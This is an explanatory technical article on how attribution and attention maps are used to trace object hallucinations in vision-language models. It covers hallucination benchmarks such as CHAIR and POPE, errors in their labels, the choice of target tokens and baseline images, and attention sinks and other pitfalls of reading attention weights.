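# Finding the image regions behind a vision-language model's answer, and using them to study object hallucination

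## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what an object hallucination is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and generates text. Researchers also call it a large vision-language model (LVLM) or a multimodal large language model (MLLM). People use VLMs to caption photographs and answer questions about them. Sometimes the generated text wrongly indicates that an object is in the image, an error called object hallucination.

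An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, scores each region of an image by how much it contributed to a chosen piece of the model's output. Researchers use these maps to find which regions, if any, contributed to a false claim. Most of the evidence comes from open models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters and may not apply to larger commercial systems.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, describe a case that will serve as an example throughout. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, reports a snowboard in a photograph that shows a surfboard but no snowboard. They trace the error to the surfboard.

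### From pixels to image tokens

Most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026). The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels yields HW/P² patches, where P is the side of a patch in pixels (*Beyond Token Stacking*, 2026). LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. Its patches are 14 pixels on a side, so each image becomes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches.

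The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers in which the patches exchange information. After these layers, the vector for a patch on the surfboard also contains some information about the sand and the person next to it. This complicates every map that scores grid positions, because the vector at a position may hold information from elsewhere in the picture.

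The connector then converts the encoder's vectors into a form that the language model can process. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector is a small two-layer network. *Imp* (2024) explains that it gives each of the 576 vectors the same length as the vectors that represent words. The converted vectors are called image tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL, another much-studied open model, the image vectors also enter the language model's input just as word vectors do.

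An image token often covers more than one patch. Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token therefore covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports four encoder features per token. This merging limits how fine a token-level map can be. A surfboard that fills a thirtieth of the image covers about 19 tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and about 9 in Gemma 3.

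### From image tokens to an answer

The language model, or decoder, receives the image tokens and the tokens of the question as one row of vectors. A text token is a word or a piece of a word. The decoder processes the row in layers, 32 of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the vector at one position after a given layer is the hidden state of that position. Leaving out a rescaling step, each layer updates a hidden state x twice:

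x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a weight for every position it can draw on, and the weights add up to one. It then adds a weighted average of the information from those positions to its own vector. People say that a model "attends" to the surfboard when these weights are large at the image tokens on the surfboard. The feed-forward step works on each position separately.

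After the last layer, the decoder turns the hidden state at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If the logit of "Yes" is 2 higher than that of "No", "Yes" is about 7.4 times as probable. The decoder picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the image, the question and all the tokens before it. Once the decoder has added "Yes" to the text, every later token depends on that "Yes" as well as on the image.

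The decoder of LLaVA-1.5 began as a text-only language model, and image input was added later. The decoder still has strong biases about which words follow which, a possible cause of hallucination discussed below.

Newer models differ from this design in ways that affect maps. Qwen3-VL feeds features from several encoder layers into several decoder layers, so image information enters the decoder at later layers as well as at the start. Qwen3.5 was trained on text and images together from the beginning, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), and has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Linear attention compresses earlier positions into a running summary and produces no table of weights between positions, so a map that needs such a table can use only a quarter of the layers.

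### Three questions about one photograph

Someone reading a map of the surfboard photograph might want to know where the surfboard is, where the model attended, or which region changed the answer. An annotator can mark the surfboard with a box without running the model. The attention weights record where the model attended. Finding which region changed the answer requires changing the image, for instance by hiding the surfboard, and checking whether the model still reports a snowboard. Localization is how well a map matches the named object's location, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used.

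The three answers can differ. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the common intuition that a sharp, concentrated attention map goes with a correct answer. They studied LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Over 3,090 questions, the number of separate spots into which attention broke up had a correlation of 0.001 with correctness, so the shape of the attention map was almost no help in predicting whether an answer was right. The attended patches still mattered to the answer. Masking the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

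Methods can also rank differently on localization and faithfulness. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues on Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, the maps from iGOS++, a gradient-based method, had their highest point inside the named object's box in 67 per cent of cases, against 54 per cent for TAM, which reads the model's internal activations. But TAM scored better on deletion and insertion, two faithfulness tests that remove or restore regions in order of their scores and track the probability of the answer.

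A map can also look convincing when the object it is meant to explain is absent. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) show maps that highlight a dog when the prompt is "cat". They explain that many methods compute a map from the vector of the prompt word, and the vectors of different words overlap. Across all pairs of 1,000 object names, the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.59. If the map depends linearly on the word vector, the "cat" map contains a scaled copy of the "dog" map. This problem may also occur in VLMs, but the study did not measure it there, because it used image-text matching models and image generators, which do not write answers.

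### What counts as an object hallucination, and how to count it

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, define object hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the objects in the image, and they set aside finer errors of number, attribute and position. Calling a yellow surfboard red is an attribute error, and saying that it lies under a man who is carrying it is a relation error. Some benchmarks also cover these finer errors. MME-Hall tests existence, count, position and colour, according to *Generate, but Verify* (2025), and *H-POPE* (2024) extends yes/no questions about objects to their attributes. The snowboard is close to the borderline, since the image does contain something board-shaped, but it counts as an object hallucination because no snowboard is in the picture.

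The older of the two standard measures is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It comes in two versions:

- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

In the paper's opening example, a model captions a photo "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photo has no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is false, so CHAIRi is 0.33, and CHAIRs for that caption is 1. To find the objects, a program uses a list of synonyms to map the caption's words onto the 80 object classes of COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs ("player" becomes "person"). It then checks them against both the object outlines and the human captions that come with each image. It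 needs both because annotators outlined only dining tables, though people call many other things tables, and people who write captions leave objects out. An invented object outside the 80 classes, such as a lighthouse, does not affect the score.

CHAIR scores depend heavily on how one asks for the caption. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the share of captions with a hallucination rose from 32.7 to 62.7 per cent, and the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words. Current papers usually ask for a detailed description and allow up to 512 tokens, as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) does, so their scores are not comparable with those from short captions.

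Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative. It asks "Is there a snowboard in the image?" and expects yes or no. The most common version uses 500 COCO images and six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects come from one of three rules:

- *random*: any object that the annotations do not list for the image
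- *popular*: the objects most frequent in the whole dataset that are absent from this image
- *adversarial*: absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in this image

Each rule gives 3,000 questions, including the same 1,500 whose correct answer is "yes". The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of the present objects it confirms). InstructBLIP, the best model in the 2023 test, scored 89.3 on random, 83.5 on popular and 78.5 on adversarial questions. This drop fits the finding that VLMs tend to hallucinate common objects and objects that often appear with those in the image.

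Li and colleagues support the claim that POPE is stable with LLaVA's scores under four prompt wordings, where the standard deviation was 0.78 for POPE's F1 and 3.22 for CHAIRi. But LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95 per cent of POPE's questions. A model that always says yes gets an F1 of 66.7 whatever the wording, and LLaVA's four scores lay between 66.7 and 68.7. Part of the stability therefore comes from LLaVA answering "yes" to almost every question. The agreement between another model's POPE answers and its captions is better evidence for POPE. Of the 1,445 objects that MiniGPT-4 said were absent when asked, only 5 appeared in its captions.

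### When the label is wrong

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's annotations, which contain mistakes. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 images and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for every question.

| Original POPE label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (same in all three sets) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
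| "No", adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The corrected version, RePOPE, flips the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions. On the random set, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models, because the correct answer to about 140 questions changed from "yes" to "no" and models had answered "yes" to many of them. InternVL2.5-26B went from 60 such errors to 111. Ranked by average score over the three sets, the same model fell from first to tenth of 17, although the scores are so close that small changes reorder the models. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that the full benchmark has 27,000 questions from three datasets. RePOPE covers only the COCO images, so it leaves two thirds of those questions unchecked.

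Label errors add noise to model rankings, but they can reverse the explanation when a researcher studies errors one at a time. COCO's annotators missed some people in the background or behind glass. A model that answers "yes, there is a person" then counts as hallucinating, and a good map will highlight the actual person, which a researcher may mistake for the region that misled the model. Labels that name absent objects hide the cases of most interest. COCO labels a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, so a model that confuses them is marked correct, though it has made the same kind of mistake as taking a surfboard for a snowboard.

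*SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that decides when a VLM should inspect an image more closely. Under POPE's labels, 234 of the answers this system gave after a single view were wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of those answers were right, 41 were ambiguous and only 56 were wrong. The system had already classified all 234 as safe to give without a second look, so label errors probably account for a larger share of these apparent mistakes than of a VLM's apparent mistakes in general.

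### Misreading or language prior

If the label is right and the snowboard is absent, the model may have misread something visible, taking the outline of the surfboard for that of a snowboard. Or it may have followed its language prior, which is what it would say from the text alone. With a yes/no question, the prior can be a habit of saying yes. In a caption, its influence grows as the sentence goes on. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the word "sitting" often comes before a hallucinated dining table, and that hallucinated objects appear late, on average as the sixth word of nine.

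They also tried to separate the two causes. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the previous words alone, then checked which would have made the captioner's mistake. In one case, the captioner added a fork to its description of a plate of broccoli. The image model predicted a bowl, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction was "fork". Captioners that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's. These were small captioning systems from 2018, and an error that a language model would also make may still have had another cause.

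Attribution maps could test this more directly, on the VLM itself. If the model mistook the surfboard for a snowboard, hiding the surfboard should lower the probability of "snowboard". If it relied on the prior, hiding any region should leave the probability about the same. Chen and colleagues point out that comparing the full image with no image is not enough, because the probability can rise and then fall as regions are restored one by one.

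Some hallucinations fit neither description well. Rohrbach and colleagues found that captioning models tend to mention a laptop when the picture contains a cat. The model has recognised the cat correctly and inferred the laptop from what usually appears with cats, so a map for "laptop" could well highlight the cat, and hiding the cat could remove the laptop from the caption. A VLM might likewise report a snowboard because it sees a person in a thick suit under a grey sky. The map would then mark a region that changed the answer, even though the model read that region correctly.

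## Choosing which part of the answer to explain

Before making an attribution map, a researcher has to choose the number it will explain, called the target. For an image classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the predicted class. A VLM calculates new probabilities for every token of its answer, so the researcher must pick one token, combine several or compare two.

### One word, a whole sentence or a choice between two words

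For the caption "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves", Chen and colleagues make one map for the whole sentence, one for "cat" and one for "bananas". The sentence map has to cover "is" and "with" as well as "cat", and such words hardly depend on the picture. Their results for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO captions suggest how much this dilutes a map:

| Target | Insertion | Deletion | Gap |
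|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.597 | 0.455 | 0.142 |
| Tokens that change by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked | 0.534 | 0.281 | 0.253 |
| Object words | 0.640 | 0.205 | 0.435 |

Each score is the target's average probability as regions return (insertion) or disappear (deletion). A wide gap between the two scores means that the map's highest-ranked regions strongly affect the target's probability. All three rows use the same mapping method. The object words come only from captions whose objects have annotated boxes, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

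For a yes/no question, the usual target is the first token of the answer. *AnswerMap* (2026), which describes a method for mapping an answer from its output probabilities alone, uses only the logits of the two possible answers:

p(yes) = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

This value depends only on the difference z_yes − z_no, which can behave quite unlike the ordinary probability of "Yes". Suppose that hiding a patch of sand lowers "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.40 and "No" from 0.30 to 0.20, because the model becomes more likely to open with "The". A map for "Yes" alone would attribute a drop of 0.20 to the sand. A map for the difference would attribute nothing to it, because "Yes" is still twice as likely as "No". "Yes" and "yes" are also separate tokens, so Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, take the highest value among the spellings of each answer.

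The same idea works for any two words. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the text-only model GPT-2 the opening "Can you stop the dog from" and ask why it continues with "barking". An explanation of "barking" alone usually gives most weight to the preceding word, "from", which would fit "crying" or "walking" equally well. Asking why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" gives a more informative explanation. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) defines the target of such an explanation as the logit of the chosen word minus the logit of the alternative.

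### Keeping the answer fixed while the image changes

If a researcher hides the surfboard and asks for a new caption, the model may word the whole sentence differently, leaving no matching position at which to compare the probability of "snowboard". *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 answers that Leonardo da Vinci created a painting. Given a fully blurred version of the image, the model names Vincent van Gogh in a sentence with a different structure.

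They therefore give the model the original answer together with the altered image and record the probability of each token in that answer. This takes only one pass through the model, because the full answer is already supplied. *AnswerMap* does the same with an answer that is a location. It keeps the point that Qwen3-VL-4B chose in the real photograph and makes new maps from other images. The map from the real photograph ranked the chosen point above a random one 82 per cent of the time. With a blank image or a different photograph, this fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance.

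When the answer is fixed, its earlier tokens may make a later word easy to predict without the image. In the painting example, the later pieces of the name, such as "ardo" and "inci", stay likely when the image is blurred because the text already contains the start of "Leonardo". Similarly, if "snowboard" splits into "snow" and "board", the probability of "board" depends little on the image. And if the answer is "Yes, there is a snowboard under his arm", the model has already committed to an answer with "Yes", so a map for "snowboard" may miss the region that led to the "Yes".

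### Selecting the tokens that depend on the image

Xing and colleagues use the fixed answer to decide which tokens to explain. They compare the real image with a baseline image, which stands for "no visual information", and compute a log-likelihood ratio for each token:

LLR_t = ln P(token t | earlier tokens, question, real image) − ln P(token t | earlier tokens, question, baseline image)

These ratios add up to the log-likelihood ratio of the whole answer. The method keeps every token whose ratio exceeds a threshold, except the first token of the answer, which often determines how the rest of the sentence goes. The target is the summed log-probability of the tokens it keeps:

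f = Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens, question, image), summed over the kept tokens

Suppose a word has a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.1 without it. Its log ratio is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1) = ln 8, or about 2.1. The word "of", with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.94, has a log ratio of about 0.01. A threshold of 1 would keep the first word and drop "of". If no other token passes, f is ln 0.8 = −0.22 with the full image and ln 0.1 = −2.30 with the baseline. A mapping method such as iGOS++ then searches for the regions that account for this difference.

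On LLaVA-1.5, the selection beat the whole-sentence target in four of six comparisons on deletion and insertion, and most of the differences were small. It also cannot handle a bare "Yes", because the rule excludes the first token and that answer has no others.

The same ratio can indicate whether an answer as a whole depends on the image. Xing and colleagues measured how often full blur lowered an answer's probability by less than 30 per cent:

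| Model | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.3% | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 16.3% | 4.7% | 13.6% |
| Cambrian | 3.3% | 4.2% | 1.1% |

All three benchmarks are designed to contain questions that require the image. MMVP has 300 questions about images that CLIP, an image encoder, fails to tell apart. A quarter of LLaVA-1.5's MMVP answers barely changed, possibly because the model uses CLIP, which may not have passed on the detail in question. The measure can also overstate dependence on the image when answers are long. If each of 20 tokens loses 2 per cent of its probability, the whole answer loses 33 per cent, although no single token depends much on the image.

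Xing and colleagues kept only the questions on which all three models' scores changed clearly between the two images, since there is no difference for a map to explain when the scores are the same. This left 35 per cent of the questions in MMVP, 47 per cent in MMStar and 34 per cent in CV-Bench. Their findings about which image regions the models use therefore apply only to questions on which the image made a clear difference.

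Other researchers also find that a few tokens account for most of the dependence on the image. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the whole distribution over possible next tokens changes. This divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio over all the tokens the model might have written at that point, weighted by their probability with the real image. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) found that 3.2 per cent of the reasoning tokens in solutions to geometry problems accounted for 74.1 per cent of the total dependence on the image.

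But selecting tokens by their ratio is risky for hallucinations, because the hallucinated word may not pass the threshold. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (Shen, Wu and Rajan, 2026) had a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and compared each token's probability under the clean image and a very noisy one. It calls a token image-invariant if its probability changes by less than about a quarter of the larger value. Most of the hallucinated objects were in this group, and so were most of the real ones. When the clean image gives the higher probability, a change of a quarter is a log-likelihood ratio of ln(1 ÷ 0.75), or about 0.29, so any threshold above that would drop all these words. Someone studying a hallucinated "snowboard" should therefore choose the word by hand.

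Shen and colleagues conclude that the language side of the model is the main cause of these hallucinations. They report that about 95 per cent of hallucinations occur within three tokens of an image-invariant token, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion, since most tokens in a caption are image-invariant. A word can also depend on the image even if its probability is the same with and without the image.

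### When the probability rises and then falls

Chen and colleagues object that comparing only two images can miss changes in a word's probability between them. Suppose "snowboard" has a probability of 0.30 with a blank image. Restoring the surfboard raises it to 0.80. As the sea and the sand return, the model gets better evidence of a beach, and the probability falls back to 0.30. The log-likelihood ratio is then ln(0.30 ÷ 0.30) = 0, so the word wrongly appears not to depend on the image.

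Their method, EAGLE, restores the regions one at a time, starting with those that best support the target. It then computes an influence score from the probabilities along the way:

I = Σ_r (p_r − p_min)

Here p_r is the probability of the token after r regions have been put back, and p_min is the lowest of these values. If the five steps in the example give 0.80, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, the score is 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0 = 1.60. A token whose probability stays at 0.30 throughout scores 0, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the token comes from the language prior.

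The score can also miss a word's dependence on the image, because the sum starts after the first region is restored. If that region alone raises a word's probability from 0.10 to 0.90 and it stays there, every p_r equals p_min and the score is 0, while the log-likelihood ratio would be ln 9, or about 2.2. Including the blank image as a starting step would fix this. A small positive score is hard to interpret, because EAGLE orders the regions partly by how much they raise the probability, so some of the rise may come from the search.

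Anyone who reuses the score should check which version the code computes. The pseudocode in the paper's supplement adds up p_max − p_r instead, which gives 0.90 in the example. Both versions give 0 for a flat line, but they can rank words in opposite orders. The main formula gives higher scores to words that rise early and stay high, while the pseudocode gives higher scores to words that stay low for most of the sequence.

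### Explaining the wrong answer or the correct one

When a VLM wrongly answers "Yes" to "Is there a snowboard in the image?", the obvious target to explain is "Yes". The map then marks the regions that made "Yes" more likely, which should include the surfboard in the example photograph. The map cannot show whether the model mistook the surfboard for a snowboard, or recognised the surfboard and inferred a snowboard from the scene.

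Chen and colleagues instead explain "No", the correct answer that the model did not give. Regions with high scores now support the absence of a snowboard, and the misleading region lowers the probability of "No". If "Yes" and "No" share almost all the probability, whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The two maps then contain the same information in reverse, and a reader who does not know which answer is being explained could mistake evidence against a snowboard for the cause of the "Yes" answer. A map for "No" can also be hard to compute when the model is very confident in "Yes". The probability of "No" may stay near zero until the surfboard disappears, which makes the other regions hard to rank.

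Explaining the correct answer requires knowing it. A labelled benchmark provides the answer, and Chen and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the hallucination. When a caption contains a false word, the correct answer is harder to define, because many continuations would have been correct. "Surfboard" is a natural alternative to "snowboard", and the difference between their logits is a useful target. The object's long flat shape supports both words, so it would largely cancel out, leaving the regions that favoured "snowboard" over "surfboard", such as a grey sky. But this map explains only why the model chose one word over the other, not why it mentioned a board at all. A different alternative, such as "towel", would give a different map.

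### Choosing an image that stands for no information

Every comparison with "no image" needs an actual picture as its baseline. Xing and colleagues want this picture to contain as little visual information as possible but still resemble a natural photograph, so that it does not provoke odd behaviour. They compared a blurred image, a blank image with all values at zero, and random noise. On MMVP, the insertion scores were 0.811 for blur, 0.696 for noise and 0.644 for blank. The deletion scores were much closer, and on CV-Bench noise did slightly better than blur. Blur preserves coarse shapes and colours, which may give insertion an easier starting point. For the same reason, a blurred surfboard may still look enough like a snowboard to keep the word "snowboard" likely, so the log-likelihood ratio would understate how much the word depends on the image.

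Studies of image classifiers show how much the baseline can change a map:

- With a black baseline, dark regions tend to get low scores even when they matter. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) explains this for Integrated Gradients, a method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. A surfer's black wetsuit would score close to zero.
- RISE, which hides random parts of the image, highlighted more or fewer people in the same photograph depending on the baseline, according to *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021).
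- *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons, in which an all-zero baseline gave unreliable maps and an average image from the same field did better.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) concludes that none of the common fills has a clear justification. The choice may matter less when one hides only a small part of the image and checks whether the answer changes. In *AnswerMap*'s test of this kind on Qwen3-VL-4B, hiding the eighth of the image that its own map scored highest changed 53.4 per cent of correct answers with a grey fill and 54.0 per cent with blur. For the other mapping methods in the test, the results with the two fills differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

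A grey image is less neutral when it replaces the whole picture. Zhang and colleagues use one to measure the language prior in questions about colour, material and state, such as whether a jacket is leather. They collected 10,791 answers from three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, all to questions whose correct answer was "no". Hallucination correlated at 0.76 to 0.84 with the yes-minus-no difference for the real image, but at only 0.07 to 0.18 with the difference for the grey image. They infer that the language prior does not drive these errors. The high correlation largely follows from how the test is set up, because the difference for the real image is positive when the model says "yes", and every "yes" here is a hallucination. The low correlation is more informative, but a plain grey rectangle is evidence that there is no leather jacket. A model that answers "no" may be describing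 the rectangle correctly and could still have a strong prior towards "yes".

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which is about medical images, argues for a baseline that lacks evidence for the target but is still a plausible image close to the original. For the false snowboard, this would be the same man on the same beach without the surfboard. This edit would test the surfboard's influence more directly than a grey image. But someone has to suspect the surfboard before removing it, and the edit must not change anything else that affects the answer.

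## Maps read from attention weights

Reading a map from attention weights takes the least extra computation, because the model already computes them while producing an answer. LVLM-Interpret, an interactive tool from 2024, displays the weights over the image so that users can see which patches the model attended to when it generated a word. Such a map takes only a few lines of code to produce, but it depends on choices that are easy to overlook.

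### Turning weights into a map

Each layer of the decoder performs attention several times in parallel, and researchers call each of these parallel operations a head. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads in total. In every head, each position has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight that position t gives to position j depends on how well the query of t matches the key of j:

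α(t, j) = exp(q_t · k_j ÷ √d) ÷ Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i ÷ √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all positions up to t. The head then adds up the value vectors of these positions, each multiplied by its weight. To make a map for one word of the answer, a researcher

1. takes the weights from the position that predicts the word to all the image tokens,
2. chooses some layers and heads and averages their weights,
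3. divides each score by the total, so that the scores within the image add up to one, and
4. arranges the scores in the patch grid (24 by 24 in LLaVA-1.5) and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

The model predicts "snowboard" at the position just before it in the text, so the attention weights at "snowboard" itself give a map for the next word. For yes/no questions, even the map from the correct position cannot explain why the model answered "Yes" rather than "No", because the logits of both answers come from that position and the map is identical for both.

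The average in the second step can also hide the useful heads. If one head in Qwen3-VL-8B puts 0.3 of its attention on the surfboard and the other heads put none there, the surfboard's average over all 1,152 heads is about 0.0003.

### Attention rollout

The weights in one layer describe only one step of the computation. A patch of sand that the answer position attends to in layer 20 may contain information that it took from the surfboard in layer 5. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace such indirect routes back to the input. It averages the heads of each layer into one table of weights, A, and mixes this table with the identity matrix I, which represents the part of each hidden state that the layer leaves unchanged. It then multiplies the tables of all L layers:

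Â_ℓ = ½ A_ℓ + ½ I

R = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1

The map is the answer position's row of R, restricted to the image tokens. Suppose a model has two layers. The answer position's attention weight on the sand is 0.4 in the second layer, and the sand's attention weight on the surfboard is 0.6 in the first. Halving these weights gives 0.2 and 0.3, so the route through the sand adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the surfboard's score.

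Rollout assumes that all heads matter equally and that attention contributes half of every update. It treats a weight as the amount of information moved, regardless of what the value vector contains, and it leaves out the feed-forward steps. In decoders, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first position can therefore attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it stays there. Over dozens of layers, scores drift towards the start of the sequence, which may favour the top of the image over the bottom. *AnswerMap* reports that on Qwen3-VL-4B, hiding the regions that rollout ranked highest changed answers about as often as hiding random ones.

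### Attention sinks

Some image tokens receive a lot of attention regardless of the question. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls them visual sink tokens and reports that most lie in the background. Their hidden states have extremely large values in a few dimensions. Masking these tokens hardly affected the model's performance, and they contributed very little to the output of the attention layers.

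A token with a large attention weight can contribute little to a head's output, because the head multiplies each weight by the token's value vector. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1, while a surfboard patch has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.05 and the surfboard patch one of length 0.2, but a map of the weights would show the sink as ten times brighter.

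*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sinks are in ten VLMs. The researchers used V\*, a benchmark that tests fine visual detail and marks the queried object with a box. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if all image tokens shared attention equally. In seven of the models, sinks took between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image. Pixtral-12B had about one sink per image, which took 76 per cent of that attention. These figures come from the layer where sinks were strongest in each model, so a map averaged over many layers may be less affected.

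The sinks seem to come mainly from the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models. Sinks received 2 per cent of the attention within the image in the first and 24 per cent in the second. Language models already have a text-sink, a text position whose key attracts nearly every query. In models with visual sinks, those sinks' keys pointed in a similar direction to the text-sink's key. Zhang, Martin and colleagues copied the text-sink's key onto eight random image tokens in four models. Those tokens received 91 to 97 per cent of the attention within the image, so a patch can be bright on an attention map regardless of what it shows. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9 per cent.

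This direction was also a more reliable sign of a sink than the size of the hidden state, a sign close to the one Kang and colleagues describe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the direction scored at least 0.99 in all seven models, while the size of the hidden state scored as low as 0.25.

To clean a map, Zhang, Martin and colleagues shift each sink's key so that it matches the text-sink no better than a typical image key does. In four models, the freed attention went back to the text-sink and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but the maps changed far more. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the token with the most attention was inside the queried object's box in none of the images before the edit and in 47 per cent after it. The figure rose from zero to 72 per cent in InternVL3.5-8B but only to 16 per cent in Pixtral-12B, so removing sinks does not guarantee that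 the map peaks on the object.

Cleaning is riskier in Gemma 4. In most of its layers, a position can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding positions, so the text-sink is often out of reach. A few image tokens then act as sinks instead, but they have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of what attention passes on in those layers. The edit left most of their attention in place, yet it changed the output of the 12-billion-parameter model much more than it changed the outputs of the other families. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, also found that explicitly using sinks that form in the vision encoder improved results on mathematical, logical and geometric problems. A method that deletes every sink may therefore remove information that some models use.

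Attention also gathers at the edges of the picture. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports this for four VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, on 1,800 image-question pairs. It measures enrichment, which is a region's share of the attention divided by its share of the patches. The outermost ring of a 24 by 24 grid has 92 patches, or 16 per cent of the total. If the ring received 48 per cent of the attention, its enrichment would be 3. Someone whose attention map highlights a strip of sand along the bottom of the surfboard photograph should check whether the same strip is highlighted for unrelated questions.

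### Little attention to the image, and mixed image tokens

*AnswerMap* notes, citing earlier work, that image tokens receive only a tiny share of the total attention in deep layers. Much of the rest goes to the text-sink. In the seven models without Gemma 4's restriction, Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that this position received 40 to 65 per cent of the attention from the question, averaged over the layers they examined.

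Rescaling the scores to add up to one hides the image's total share of the attention. If the image receives 40 per cent of the attention for one word and 2 per cent for another, divided among the patches in the same proportions, the two rescaled maps are identical. A false "snowboard" that came almost entirely from the language prior would still produce a map with bright patches, so it helps to report the image's total share next to the map. A map with a low share can still be useful. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers concentrate on a few regions that contain the evidence for the answer, even when the model answers wrongly.

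A bright patch also may not show where in the image the information came from, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. The decoder mixes it further, since each image token can attend to those before it. Removing sinks does not solve this problem. Rollout could trace the mixing inside the decoder, but tracing it back to the pixels would also require the encoder's attention tables.

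### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute began with text-only models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction, so the weights a model uses cannot be the only explanation of its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights after training without changing the rest of the model, so the alternative weights might never occur in a trained model. They trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. The resulting weights were less useful than the original ones when given to a simpler model, which suggests that the original weights contained information about the task. In their view, an explanation can have value even if another one is possible.

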